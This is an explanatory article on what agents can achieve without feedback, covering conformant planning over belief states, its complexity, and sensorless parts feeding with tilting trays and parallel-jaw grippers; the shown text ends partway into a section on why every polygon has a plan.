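# What an agent can accomplish when it acts without any feedback from the world

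## What counts as acting without feedback

An agent acts without feedback when nothing that happens after it begins can change what it does next. For example, a lawn sprinkler on a timer comes on at six in the morning whether or not it is raining. Roboticists, planning researchers and control engineers have studied such agents for decades, partly because sensors cost money and add noise, and partly because many jobs don't need them. LaValle remarks in the textbook *Planning Algorithms* (2006) that an agent can solve many important tasks without ever sensing which specific state the world is in.

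Suppose a robot has to reach the north-west corner of an empty square room but doesn't know where in the room it is. It can drive north long enough to meet the wall from any starting point, then west long enough to reach the corner. Goldberg uses this example in *Orienting Polygonal Parts without Sensors* to introduce robot planning under uncertainty. The robot needs no camera, touch sensor or position fix, because the walls remove the uncertainty about its position.

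### The basic terms

The room is ten metres square, and the robot moves at half a metre per second. A *state* is a complete description of everything that matters to the task, here the robot's two coordinates. An *action* is something the agent can do, such as driving north for twenty seconds. The *transition model* is the rule that gives the next state, or the possible next states, for each state and action. For example, driving north for twenty seconds puts the robot against the north wall without changing its east–west position. The *goal* is a set of states, which here contains only the corner.

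The robot cannot work with its true state, since it does not know it. It can work with a *belief state*, the set of states the world might be in given what the agent knows. (Where probabilities are available, the belief state is a probability distribution over those states.) Bonet and Geffner (2000), in *Planning with Incomplete Information as Heuristic Search in Belief Space*, give the rule for updating it. Write F(a, s) for the set of states that may follow when the agent takes action a in state s. If the belief state is b, then after action a it becomes

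b_a = { s : s ∈ F(a, s′) for some s′ ∈ b }.

The belief state b starts as the whole floor. Driving north reduces it to the line along the north wall, and driving west then reduces it to a single point. The task is finished when b contains only goal states. Planning programs find action sequences that achieve this by searching through belief states instead of individual states.

The robot's two drives are a *fixed plan*, a sequence of actions that the agent chooses in advance and carries out whatever happens. It is also a *conformant plan*, meaning it reaches the goal from every possible starting state and under every possible outcome of its actions.

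Suppose instead that a charger is in either the north-west or the north-east corner, and the robot must finish beside it. Driving north still helps, but the robot must then turn west or east. With a camera, it could follow a *contingent plan*, in which the agent chooses between branches during execution according to what it observes. It would go north, look, and turn towards the charger. Without a camera, it can commit to west or toss a coin, and either succeeds half the time if the two corners are equally likely. Both are *blind policies*, rules for acting whose actions are independent of the state of the world. The term comes from *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, an essay on a result in control theory. The essay counts random rules as blind so long as they use no information about the world. It illustrates the idea with earplugs, which dampen noise without registering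 it, unlike noise-cancelling headphones, which measure the incoming sound to cancel it.

Control engineers distinguish *open-loop* control, where later actions cannot depend on feedback, from *closed-loop* control, where they can, but definitions of open loop differ. Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004) defines it as control with zero mutual information between the controller and the state of the system. Mutual information is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another, so under this definition nobody could learn anything about the state from the controller's setting. Their examples are a throttle and a hand brake. Li, Jin and colleagues' *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the settings in which researchers train and test language-model agents, allows an open-loop agent one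 observation at the start, before it runs through a predetermined sequence.

A robot that glances once at the charger and then drives with its camera off is therefore open-loop for Li and colleagues and closed-loop for Touchette and Lloyd. It is best described as open-loop but not blind. It is open-loop because nothing it learns after setting off can alter its course, and its policy is not blind because its route depends on where the charger was. What the robot saw before moving is *initial information*. *Feedback* is information about the world that reaches the agent after it has started to act and can change its later actions.

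These definitions usually overlook information about time. To drive north for twenty seconds, the robot must be able to tell when twenty seconds are up. LaValle's research page *Robot Brains and Information Spaces* describes what engineers classically call open-loop control as control with perfect feedback about time. Accurate timing hardly matters in the empty room, because the robot does no harm by continuing to drive against a wall. It could drive for thirty seconds instead of twenty to allow for a motor running a third too slow. Timing matters a great deal, however, to a robot that must stop in the middle of an open floor.

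### Five things "no feedback" can mean

People use "acting without feedback" for at least five separate restrictions that have little in common. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) counts success signals, intermediate state changes, execution traces, errors, rewards and verifier judgments as environment feedback, and an experimenter can remove one of these while leaving the others in place.

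The agent may be unable to observe the starting state. Strictly speaking, this is a shortage of initial information, and it can occur with or without later feedback. The robot in the room has this problem, but HuggingGPT, a system in which a language model directs other models, does not. Li and colleagues describe the model as planning a complete sequence of tasks from the user's request and receiving no feedback while the sequence runs.

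In its central meaning, acting without feedback is acting with no view of the state during execution, though how much an agent can see is a matter of degree. A web agent that sees only the current tab gets an incomplete picture after each click, but it still gets feedback, so Li and colleagues treat partial observability and open-loop operation as separate attributes. Even a working sensor may fail to distinguish two states that matter. Bonet and Geffner note that different states can produce the same observation, which then only narrows the belief state.

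A third possibility is that the agent receives no report of success or failure. Goldberg credits the roboticist Michael Erdmann with distinguishing goals that a robot can reach from goals that it can recognise having reached. An agent following a conformant plan doesn't need the report, because it can infer success from the plan itself. Without a report, though, an agent that gambles loses the chance to try again. For example, a robot that has gone west on a guess and cannot tell whether it is beside the charger has no reason to prefer staying put to crossing the room.

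Reports also vary in quality. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents real software bugs to fix and scored the fixes with the official tests of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from public code repositories. Of the failed repairs by two commercial agents, 81 to 100 per cent had passed the checks that the agent itself chose to run. Those agents had feedback from running code but no accurate report of whether the repair had succeeded. In *ExecCritic* (2026), a repair agent solved 81.5 per cent of one set of bugs with no tests, 85.7 per cent with tests written by a model, and 89.7 per cent with the true test results.

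An agent may also be unable to learn between attempts. A darts player cannot steer a dart after letting go of it, so each throw is open-loop, but the player sees where the dart lands and adjusts the next throw. A player who couldn't see the board would stop improving. In robotics, Goldberg mentions work that used automated experiments instead of mechanical analysis to establish what each action does to a part. A machine set up this way could run without sensors even though its plan came from observation. The opposite combination is common with language models. Li and colleagues call training on a static dataset open-loop because it doesn't expose the model to the consequences of its own outputs, but a developer can later use the same model in a closed loop.

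Finally, the agent may have no contact with the world beyond a single output, which restricts what it does as well as what it learns. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) contrasts a system that produces one answer and stops with an agent that acts, receives feedback and acts again. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) study the first kind of system as a safety measure. Their "oracle" can only answer questions over one channel, though they stress that its answers still affect the world.

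Three systems combine these restrictions in different ways. Goldberg's part-feeding machine receives flat-sided parts at unknown angles and turns them to a known orientation, up to symmetry, by closing a pair of parallel jaws on them at a series of angles. A program computes the jaw angles from the part's shape, and the machine senses nothing. The most restricted repair agent that Lin and colleagues tested may read, search and edit files, but it is told not to run the project's tests or scripts, which would fail anyway because the software they depend on is missing. Armstrong and O'Rourke's "counterfactual oracle" answers questions. Most of the time it shuts down with no reward before anyone reads its answer. Occasionally the designers hide the answer from everyone, and an automatic system waits for the real outcome and scores the answer against it.

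| | Part-feeding machine | Program-repair agent without tests | Question-answering system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look at the starting state | Lacks | Has: reads the code | Partial: receives the question |
| View of the state during execution | Lacks | Partial: can reread files, cannot watch the program run | Lacks |
| Report of success or failure | Lacks | Lacks | Lacks for answers that people read |
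| Learning between attempts | Lacks | Lacks: each run starts from a fresh copy | Only from hidden answers |
| Contact beyond a single output | Has: squeezes repeatedly | Has: many reads and edits | Lacks |

The part feeder has the least information of the three, yet it is the most dependable, because Goldberg proved that a suitable sequence of squeezes exists for every polygonal part. The number of missing feedback channels is therefore a poor guide to what an agent can accomplish.

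### What the agent keeps

None of the five restrictions limits what the agent already knows or how long it may think. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) builds this into its definitions, which describe an agent by its interaction history, the record of its calls to the environment and the observations it received. A language model that drafts a plan, criticises it and rewrites it twenty times adds nothing to that history. The paper's offline planner may make any number of such internal calls, but it receives only the task description from the environment.

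The agent can also simulate its actions before taking them. LaValle (2020) points out in *The sensorless case* that the path of the belief state is predictable when no observations will arrive, so the agent can compute before its first move exactly how uncertain it will be after its last. A language model can supply the transition model for this simulation. Li and colleagues cite WebDreamer, which uses one to predict how a web page will change in response to an action.

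If an agent knows the starting state and has an accurate model in which every action has exactly one outcome, it can calculate each later state and every observation a sensor would have delivered. It already knows which branch of a contingent plan it would take, so it can follow a fixed plan and do just as well without feedback. LaValle (2020) states the general principle in *8.1 Motivation*, the opening of a textbook chapter on feedback, where he says that feedback is needed because future states are unpredictable. A more capable agent, with a better model of the world and more skill at searching for plans, can predict more of the future and so loses less without feedback, at least where its model is accurate.

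That condition is hard to meet. LaValle observes that control engineers routinely add feedback even to systems whose equations contain no uncertainty, because the real system may end up somewhere the equations did not predict. An agent's confidence in its own simulation is weak evidence that the simulation is right. Some facts also can't be worked out by reasoning alone. If a fair coin decided which corner holds the charger and the robot hasn't learned the result, even the best possible planner will finish in the wrong corner half the time.

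Feedback never lowers the best result an agent could achieve, provided that observing uses no resources. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove a version of this for their tasks. An agent that can observe may fetch the task description, run the offline planner internally and follow the resulting plan without observing again, so it can always match the offline planner if it is allowed enough calls. Touchette and Lloyd likewise treat open-loop controllers as the subclass of closed-loop controllers that ignore the available information. Both statements concern what is possible, and a real agent may use its observations badly and do worse with them than without them.

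### Questions to ask of any case

An assessment of what a particular agent could do without feedback can proceed in this order.

1. What exactly is withheld? The five restrictions have different effects, and a clock or a single look at the start may be all the agent needs.
2. Does a sure plan exist? Goldberg notes that some problems have none, because the starting uncertainty is too great for any sequence of actions. Small changes in the goal can settle the matter. If the robot must finish beside the charger, no fixed plan is certain to work. If it only has to touch the charger at some point, it can drive north, then west, then all the way east.
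3. If there is no sure plan, what does the best gamble achieve? The robot's chance is one half when the corners are equally likely, and nine in ten if it has good reason to put that much weight on one of them.
4. How fast do errors grow? A heading that is wrong by one degree carries the robot about 17 centimetres sideways over ten metres of open floor, and further the longer it drives. A wall can wipe the accumulated error out.
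5. What else observes on the agent's behalf?

Whether an agent acts without feedback depends on where one draws the boundary of the agent. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) describes the language model itself as open-loop and locates the feedback in the harness, the software around the model that passes observations back to it. Cutting that path leaves the model without feedback, but other paths may remain. A model that sends a thermostat the single instruction "hold this room at 20 degrees" needs no further information from the room, because the thermostat measures the temperature. A computer program written in one go can contain branches that the machine running it will choose between later. A person who reads an oracle's answer, tries the advice and comes back with a second question has given the oracle an observation.

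## Finding a plan that works from every possible starting state

The surest way for an agent to act without feedback is to follow a conformant plan, one that cannot fail. *Expressive Planning and Explicit Knowledge* (Goldman and Boddy, 1996) also calls such plans "fail-safe" and illustrates them with a puzzle by Drew McDermott. One of two indistinguishable packages contains a bomb, and immersing the bomb in a toilet makes it harmless. The solution is to immerse both packages, which works even though the planner never learns which one held the bomb.

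In a second version of the puzzle, only one package fits in the toilet, but the planner has a bomb detector. It can solve the puzzle with a contingent plan, inspecting one package and then immersing whichever one holds the bomb. Without the detector, no plan is certain to work. Smith and Weld (1998), in *Conformant Graphplan*, get the same result by supposing that each immersion clogs the toilet and that a clogged toilet takes no more packages. Immersing the first package works if it holds the bomb, but otherwise it prevents the planner from immersing the package that does. An agent that cannot observe can't limit an action to the case that needs it, so it needs precautions that don't interfere with one another. Smith and Weld give the example of a patient who has one of several diseases. A doctor who can't find out which one it is can still prescribe drugs for all of them, provided that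 the drugs don't interact badly.

Conformant planning can be a good choice when observing is hard and acting is easy. For instance, it may be hard to tell whether a surgical instrument is sterile, but it is easy to sterilise it.

### The problem as a search over belief states

Palacios and Geffner (2009), in *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width*, define a conformant planning problem P as a set F of facts that can each be true or false, a description I of what the agent knows about the starting state, a set O of actions, and a goal G. An action may have preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and conditional effects, such as "if C holds, L becomes true". P/s is the same problem with the starting state fixed at s. An action sequence π is a conformant plan for P if and only if it solves P/s for every state s consistent with I.

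A conformant planner must find a single sequence of actions that works from every possible starting state. If the agent could see its starting state, it would need only a plan for each state, and those plans could differ.

Palacios and Geffner's definition assumes that each action has one outcome in each state. Bonet and Geffner's rule for updating belief states also covers actions with several possible outcomes. The new belief state contains every state that might follow, so even an unpredictable action leads to exactly one new belief state. Conformant planning is therefore ordinary path-finding on a graph whose nodes are sets of states, from the set of states consistent with I to any set whose states all satisfy the goal.

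Consider a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. A robot is in one of them but doesn't know which, and it must finish in cell 3. It can move one cell left or one cell right, and a move into an end wall has no effect. Four moves left and two moves right change its belief state as follows:

{1,2,3,4,5} → {1,2,3,4} → {1,2,3} → {1,2} → {1} → {2} → {3}

No shorter plan works. Each move can remove at most one cell from the belief state, and only by pressing against a wall, so the robot needs four such moves to be certain of its position. The fourth leaves it in an end cell, two moves from the middle. The two-dimensional version is a standard test problem. *Improvements to the Generate-and-Complete Approach to Conformant Planning* (2025) uses a five-by-five grid in which the robot must reach the central cell, and solves the problem with four moves left, four up, two right and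 two down.

An agent can sometimes reach its goal without finding out where it is. *A Dynamic Epistemic Framework for Conformant Planning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2016) gives the example of a spy who has a map of a hotel but is unsure which of two neighbouring spots they are standing on. Going right and then up leads to a safe hiding place from either spot, but a different one in each case, so the spy ends up safe without knowing where they are.

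If the two ends of the corridor are joined, the five cells form a ring with no walls. Moving left takes the robot from cell 1 to cell 5, and from any other cell to the one on its left. Two robots that started in different cells and made the same moves would always be in different cells. The belief state therefore always contains all five cells and never shrinks to {3}, so no conformant plan exists.

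In any system, not just a ring, if no action takes two different states to the same state, the belief state can never get smaller, so no fixed plan can work when there are more possible starting states than goal states. The corridor has a plan because moving left takes both cell 1 and cell 2 to cell 1. Its four left moves are a reset sequence, meaning they bring the system to one known state from any start. A more intelligent robot would do no better in the ring, because none of its available actions merge two states. Adding a wall anywhere in the ring would turn it back into a corridor and make a plan possible.

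### Searching the belief states directly

Five cells have 31 non-empty subsets, but the corridor robot can reach only 15 of them, the unbroken runs of cells. A program can search those in an instant. Palacios and Geffner identify two difficulties in larger problems: storing belief states compactly and estimating how far a belief state is from the goal.

A planner can store belief states as binary decision diagrams, branching structures that test one fact at a time and keep a single copy of any part that would otherwise repeat. Suppose each of twenty packages may or may not contain a bomb. A list of the possible states has more than a million entries, but a diagram that allows every combination needs no tests. Diagrams save space when belief states are large but regular. They can still become unmanageably large when many facts depend on each other in irregular ways.

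Conformant-FF, a planner by Jörg Hoffmann and Ronen Brafman, stores the description of the start and the list of actions so far instead of writing out belief states. It uses logical tests to work out which facts must now be true. To establish that a goal is certain, it checks that no possible starting state would leave the goal false after those actions. This works well when the plan depends on knowing only a few facts for certain and when distance estimates borrowed from classical planning (planning with a known start and predictable actions) guide the search well.

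Those estimates can also mislead. At the start, the corridor robot is on average 1.2 cells from the middle. After four moves left, it is two cells away, although it has made four of the six moves it needs. The belief state {2,3,4} looks promising because it is centred on the goal, but it needs five more moves, whereas {1,2} needs three. A search that favours belief states close to the goal will keep returning to the middle of the corridor without ever determining the robot's position.

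Palacios and Geffner's timings show how differently the methods perform under the same kinds of uncertainty. They compared Conformant-FF with POND, another belief-space planner, and with their own exhaustive translation method, allowing two hours and 2.1 gigabytes of memory for each problem. The first problem below has twenty packages and one toilet, which the agent can unclog by flushing. The second is a large delivery problem. In the last two, a robot starts in one of the four corners of a square grid and must reach the centre.

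| Problem | Possible starting states | Conformant-FF | POND | Exhaustive translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty packages, one toilet | About 1 million | Under 0.1 s | 4,139 s | Out of memory |
| Deliveries | About 59,000 | 4.7 s | Over 2 hours | Over 2 hours |
| Four corners, smaller grid | 4 | 13.1 s | 1,131 s | 0.2 s |
| Four corners, larger grid | 4 | 321 s | Over 2 hours | 0.7 s |

The amount of uncertainty about the starting state is evidently a poor guide to difficulty. The bomb problem has a million starting states, but its 39-step solution just alternates twenty immersions with nineteen flushes. The corner problem has only four starting states, yet POND failed to solve it on the larger grid. It is hard for the belief-space planners because the robot must locate itself before it heads for the goal.

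### Translating the uncertainty away

The translation method turns a conformant problem into a classical one, so that an ordinary planner can solve it. The simplest version replaces each fact L with two facts, KL (L is known to be true) and K¬L (L is known to be false). If both are false, the truth of L is unknown. Each action effect "if C, then L" becomes two rules. The first makes KL true when C is known to be true. The second makes K¬L false unless C is known to be false, since the action might have made L true.

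Every plan this translation yields is a valid conformant plan, but the translation misses many others. Suppose that p or q is true at the start, the agent doesn't know which, and an action makes q true if p is true. Taking the action guarantees q, because q either was already true or becomes true because of p. The simple translation misses this plan because neither p nor q is known at the start, and the translation doesn't support reasoning by cases.

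Palacios and Geffner therefore add conditional facts, written KL/t, which mean "if t was true at the start, L is certainly true now". They call t a *tag*. Their example is a robot hand that must bring an object to place C when the object is at either A or B. The action *pick* at a place grasps the object if it is there and the hand is empty, but if the hand is already holding the object, *pick* puts it down there. The action *drop* at a place puts down whatever the hand holds. The planner follows two stories side by side, one for each tag:

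| After this action | If the object began at A | If the object began at B |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | At A | At B |
| Pick at A | In the hand | At B |
| Drop at C | At C | At B |
| Pick at B | At C | In the hand |
| Drop at C | At C | At C |

In the notation, the last row contains K at(C)/at(A) and K at(C)/at(B). Since the object began at A or at B, the planner can now apply a *merge*, an artificial action that combines the two conditional facts into K at(C). This reaches the goal, and deleting the merge leaves a conformant plan of four real actions. If the robot skipped the first drop, an object that began at A would still be in its hand when it reached B, and the second *pick* would put it down there. The cancellation rules account for this, so the classical planner rejects the shortcut.

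Tags must refer to the starting state, not the current one. Palacios and Geffner's *From Conformant into Classical Planning* (2007) explains that their earlier translation, which used conditionals about the current state, found no plan for this problem. It required a point at which the hand was certainly holding the object. The successful plan has no such point, because the hand holds the object after the first action from one starting state and after the third from the other.

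The exhaustive translation in the timings above has one tag for each possible starting state. It preserves every conformant plan, but it becomes unmanageable with a million starting states. Far fewer tags are often enough. In the five-by-five grid, the robot's column doesn't affect how its row changes, so the planner can track the five possible columns and five possible rows separately. That takes ten tags instead of 25, and a grid of a hundred by a hundred takes 200 instead of 10,000.

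*Conformant width* measures how much work a planner can save this way. Each fact L that the goal or a precondition requires has a set of statements about the uncertain start that are relevant to it through the conditions of actions' effects. The width of L is the smallest number of statements that the planner must split into cases together so that every case settles all the statements in that set. The planner may add statements of the form "p or not p" for this purpose. The width of the problem is the largest width of any such fact. The corridor has width 1, because the single statement "the robot is in cell 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5" contains all the relevant uncertainty. Palacios and Geffner prove that a translation that misses no plan takes time exponential in the width but polynomial in the rest of the problem.

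Palacios and Geffner also explain why a few tags can stand for an enormous number of states. Suppose at least one of m switches is on, and pressing button i lights a lamp if switch i is on. There are 2^m − 1 possible starting states. A plan that lights the lamp in all m states with exactly one switch on must press every button, so it also works when several switches are on. Those m states form what they call a *basis*, a subset of the starting states such that any plan that works for the whole subset works for every starting state. Every problem of bounded width has a basis of polynomial size.

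Ten of the fifteen standard test domains with reported widths have width 1. In the exceptions, uncertainties interact. For example, when a robot must collect m objects from unknown places with a gripper that holds one at a time, the width is m, because each object's position affects whether the gripper is free for the others. The planner T0 tries the translation for width 1 first and uses a complete translation if that fails. It won the conformant track of the 2006 International Planning Competition.

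Whether a planner can solve a problem can depend on how the problem is described. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of steps that each compare two positions in a list and swap the entries if they are out of order, and it must sort any list of a given length. When the problem is described by the values of the entries, it has maximal width, and the width-1 translation fails. Palacios and Geffner redescribed it with facts of the form "entry i is less than entry j". Even the simplest translation, which uses no tags, then produced networks for up to 20 entries, while Conformant-FF and POND produced them for no more than three. The new description suits the task because comparing two entries and swapping them if necessary puts them in order, whatever their order was before.

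### Planning for a few starting states and repairing the plan

Later planners look for a small set of representative starting states without calculating the width. *CPCES* (Grastien and Scala, 2020) builds a plan for a sample of starting states, then searches for a starting state from which the plan fails. If it finds one, it adds that state to the sample and plans again. It stops when no such state exists or the problem turns out to have no solution.

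In the corridor, suppose the sample begins with cell 5 alone. The shortest plan, two moves left, fails from cell 1, so cell 1 is added to the sample. A plan for both end cells needs six moves, for example four left and then two right, and it works from every other cell too. Two starting cells are enough because identical moves never let one robot overtake another, so a plan that brings robots from both ends to the goal also brings any robot that starts between them. The method is useful when a few starting states determine the whole plan. If every starting state needs its own precaution, the sample grows until it includes nearly all of them.

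The strongest recent results come from a different kind of repair, called "generate-and-complete", which finds a plan for one starting state and inserts actions until it works for the others. In the corridor, the plan for cell 1 is two moves right. The first of these moves was meant to start in cell 1, so to make the plan work from cell 5, the planner inserts four moves left before it. The resulting plan happens to work from every cell.

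The 2025 version described in *Improvements to the Generate-and-Complete Approach to Conformant Planning* uses a logical solver to look for a starting state from which the plan fails, instead of simulating the plan from every starting state. It also removes stretches of the plan that leave the belief state unchanged. It solved 989 of 1,179 problems from 50 domains, while the next-best planner, DNF, solved 784. The method can miss a plan that exists, so the 190 problems it didn't solve may still have solutions. Many test problems that planners couldn't solve in 2009 are now routine, but the worst-case difficulty of conformant planning hasn't changed.

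### How hard a conformant plan is to find

Complexity theorists classify a problem by how the time or memory needed to solve it grows with the length of its description. PSPACE contains the problems solvable with polynomial memory, and EXPSPACE those solvable with exponential memory. EXP and 2-EXP contain the problems solvable in exponential and doubly exponential time. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as any other problem in it.

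In 1999 Haslum and Jonsson, in *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information*, proved that deciding whether a conformant plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete. Rintanen (2004), in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, supplied the missing results for agents that can observe only part of the state. The following classes apply when there may be many starting states and the plan must be certain to succeed:

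| What the agent can observe | Each action has one outcome | Actions may have several outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | PSPACE | EXP |
| Nothing | EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE |
| Part of the state | EXPSPACE | 2-EXP |

If there is only one possible starting state and each action has one outcome, the agent can predict every observation, and all three rows fall to PSPACE, the class of classical planning. (If a plan need only succeed with some probability below one, Rintanen notes, the problem without observation becomes undecidable.)

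The complexity rises to EXPSPACE because there are so many belief states. With n true-or-false facts there are 2^n states and 2^(2^n) belief states, since each belief state is a set of states. Five facts give 32 states and about 4.3 billion belief states, while ten give 1,024 states and a 309-digit number of belief states. A shortest plan never visits the same belief state twice, so Haslum and Jonsson conclude that if any plan exists, there is one with at most 2^(2^n) steps.

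Rintanen's proof shows how a small problem can require an immense plan. He encodes a computer with an exponentially long memory tape as a planning problem in which the plan must spell out the computation one step at a time. The problem is too small to store the whole tape, so it tracks only one cell, and the unknown starting state determines which one. If the plan misstates the contents of any cell, it fails when that cell is the one being tracked. Since a conformant plan must succeed in every case, it has to be right about the whole tape. A computer with that much memory can count through a doubly exponential number of values before it stops, and the plan must then be equally long.

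Even a short plan can be hard to check. Simulating a classical plan once is enough to check it, but checking a conformant plan may require ruling out failure from every starting state. For example, suppose a panel has 30 switches in unknown positions and a row of buttons, each of which rings a bell if three particular switches are in particular positions. The goal is for the bell to have rung. The obvious plan is to press every button, which is conformant only if every setting of the switches triggers at least one of them. Finding a setting that triggers none, among about a billion possibilities, is an instance of satisfiability, the standard example of a problem that no known algorithm solves quickly in all cases. One such setting is enough to refute the plan, but proving that none exists may take a long argument.

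The difficulty falls sharply when plans must be short. Haslum and Jonsson showed that polynomial memory is enough to find a plan of polynomial length, but left open whether the problem was easier than that. *Planning Width Is Hard to Approximate Even Given the Unique Optimal Plan* (2026) cites later work that places the problem at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, the level of questions of the form "is there a plan such that, for every starting state, it works?" Short plans are the only ones an agent could store and carry out, so the EXPSPACE result has little bearing on the tasks most people would give to a machine.

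Complexity also depends on how one measures the size of a problem. Yu and colleagues show that finding a conformant plan needs only polynomial memory if the problem description lists every state. The EXPSPACE result applies to compact descriptions, such as one that encodes the position in a 1,024-cell corridor with ten binary digits instead of listing every cell.

### What a fixed plan can achieve once someone has found it

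In Rintanen's table, the difficulty of finding a plan does not track how much the agent can accomplish. Free observations never lower the best result an agent can achieve, but when actions can have several outcomes, plans are easiest to find with full observation and hardest with partial observation. Removing all observation from an agent that has partial observation reduces what it can do, but makes its planning problem no harder and may make it easier.

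A blind agent has no plan that is certain to work in the ring, but it can always open a safe with a hundred possible combinations by trying them all, which takes 100 steps. Both results are easy to see. In problems where a plan is hard to find, someone has to find it only once. Bonet (2006) points out in *Bounded Branching and Modalities in Non-Deterministic Planning* that a conformant plan is simple to carry out and can take less storage than a contingent one.

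He also asks what happens when an agent can observe the state only a limited number of times. Even if each observation reveals the full state, deciding whether a plan with at most k branch points exists is EXPSPACE-complete, just as it is for a plan with no branch points. A few observations may make an impossible task possible, but they don't remove the worst-case difficulty of planning the actions between them without feedback.

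Much of the power of fixed plans comes from actions whose effects depend on the hidden state. A sorting network never chooses what to do next, but each of its steps swaps two entries only if they are out of order. Haslum and Jonsson show that a few additional facts and actions let a fixed plan imitate a limited kind of branching, of the form "if this holds, do that". The mechanism that carries out the action tests the condition, so the agent still learns nothing. Effects that depend on the state also make plans hard to find. Haslum and Jonsson prove that when every action has one outcome and its effects never depend on the state, the complexity of finding a plan drops to PSPACE, however little the agent knows about the start.

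An agent can even use a fixed sequence of actions to gather information. In the game of Mastermind, a player guesses a hidden code of colours and learns after each guess how many colours are right. Bonet describes a variant in which the player must commit to all the guesses in advance. For codes with three positions and three colours, three fixed guesses are enough for the player to identify any of the 27 possible codes from the answers.

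Palacios and Geffner acknowledge that few practical problems are purely conformant. They think conformant planners are mainly useful inside contingent ones, which have to plan for stretches without useful observations and can use a conformant version of a problem to estimate distances. *Motion Generation With Environmental Constraints* (2026) explains that, for robots that handle objects, contingent planners can cope with more uncertainty than conformant ones, because a robot that feels a contact can use it both to constrain the object and to locate it.

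## Using the physical world to remove uncertainty without sensors

A plan that works from every starting state needs actions that lead from different states to the same one. Walls made this possible for the robot in the corridor, and they can do the same for loose objects in a factory. Moulding and stamping machines turn out parts that lie at random angles, but an assembly line needs them all facing the same way. Goldberg's machine is one of several kinds of *parts feeder* that align parts without sensors.

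A robot's movements are never exact, but it can still reduce its uncertainty about an object without sensors. *Nonprehensile Manipulation*, a section of LaValle's textbook, describes how compliant motions, in which an object gives way to the surfaces it touches, can do this. When a straight fence pushes a block, for example, the block turns until one side lies flat against the fence. It reaches that orientation from a range of starting angles.

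Removing uncertainty about an object's position in this way depends on the object losing energy. If someone tilts a tray steeply towards one corner, a puck in the tray comes to rest in that corner wherever it began, because it loses energy as it slides and hits the walls. In a frictionless tray with perfectly springy walls, the puck would never stop, and anyone who knew its exact motion could trace it back to its starting point, so two different starts could never lead to the same state.

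### Tilting a tray

Erdmann and Mason (1988), in *An Exploration of Sensorless Manipulation*, dropped flat objects into a tray at random angles and tilted the tray with an industrial robot arm. When the tray tilts, the object slides into a wall, along the wall and sometimes into a corner. Some tilts reduce the number of orientations the object could be in. For some objects, such as the L-shaped Allen key in *Nonprehensile Manipulation*, a series of tilts leaves only one possible orientation.

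A tray can tilt in infinitely many directions, too many to search. Goldberg explains that Erdmann and Mason used the object's shape to group directions that have the same effect, which left a finite number of choices. Their planner then searched breadth-first, trying all one-tilt plans, then all two-tilt plans, and so on. The search was certain to find a plan if one existed, but nobody had a limit on how many tilts a plan might need, and therefore on how long the search might take.

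Erdmann and Mason report that in the robot trials, "sometimes the programs work". Their planner used a simple model of sliding. A sequence that leaves one possible orientation in such a model can leave several in a real tray, for instance if the real object sticks where the modeled one slides.

Erdmann and Mason also observe that sensorless strategies still perform conditional actions, using mechanical decisions instead of querying the environment. A sorting network, for example, swaps two entries only if they are out of order. In the tray, the right tilt can turn an Allen key that lies the wrong way but leave a correctly oriented one in place.

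### Squeezing a part between parallel jaws

The traditional parts feeder is a vibrating bowl with a spiral track. Parts climb the track, and blades and cut-outs along it send any part lying the wrong way back to the start. Designers work out the track by trial and error, which typically takes a month for each new part, according to *Geometry and Part Feeding*, by van der Stappen, Berretty and colleagues. Goldberg designed his parallel-jaw machine so that a program could adapt it to a new part. In each *squeeze*, the gripper turns to some angle, closes its jaws as far as they will go and opens them again.

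For each orientation of the part, the *diameter function* gives the distance between the jaws when both just touch it. As the jaws close, the part turns in whichever direction reduces this distance. It stops at a local minimum, where at least one edge lies flat against a jaw.

When two jaws squeeze a rectangle 3 centimetres long and 2 centimetres wide, the distance between them depends on the rectangle's angle θ, measured from the orientation in which its long sides lie flat against the jaws. From 0° to 90°, the distance is 3 sin θ + 2 cos θ. It rises from 2 centimetres at 0° to a peak at 56.3°, where a diagonal stands straight across the gap, then falls to 3 centimetres at 90°. The closing jaws turn the rectangle in whichever direction shortens this distance, so a rectangle that starts at 50° turns back to 0°, and one that starts at 60° turns on to 90°.

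The *squeeze function*, s(θ), gives the part's orientation after the squeeze. It is a step function, because every orientation between two neighbouring peaks of the diameter function ends at the minimum between them:

| Orientation before the squeeze | Orientation after it |
|---|---|
| −56.3° to 56.3° | 0° |
| 56.3° to 123.7° | 90° |
| 123.7° to 236.3° | 180° |
| 236.3° to 303.7° | 270° |

One squeeze reduces infinitely many orientations to four. To reduce them further, Goldberg's algorithm works backward from the end of the plan, looking for wider and wider ranges of orientations that the remaining squeezes can handle.

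1. Find the widest single step. Here it is 112.6° wide. If the part is anywhere in that range before the last squeeze, its final orientation is certain.
2. Find the widest range of orientations that one squeeze narrows to less than 112.6°. A wide step and the narrow step beside it cover 180°, and their outcomes are only 90° apart. Adding a third step would put the outcomes 180° apart, which is too much.
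3. Repeat with the new range in place of the old one. Stop when the range is as wide as the period of the squeeze function, the angle after which its pattern of steps repeats. For a rectangle the period is 180°, so the algorithm stops with a plan of two squeezes.

The gripper then carries out the plan forward. It squeezes at 0°, which leaves the rectangle at 0° or 90° (ignoring half-turns, which don't change how a rectangle looks). It turns by 45°, so the rectangle is at −45° or 45° relative to the jaws. Both angles lie inside the wide step, so a second squeeze brings the long sides flat against the jaws. The plan has 11.3° to spare on each side, so it tolerates a small slip between squeezes.

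### Why every polygon has a plan

The algorithm would fail if it reached a range it could not widen. Goldberg proves that this never happens before the plan is complete.

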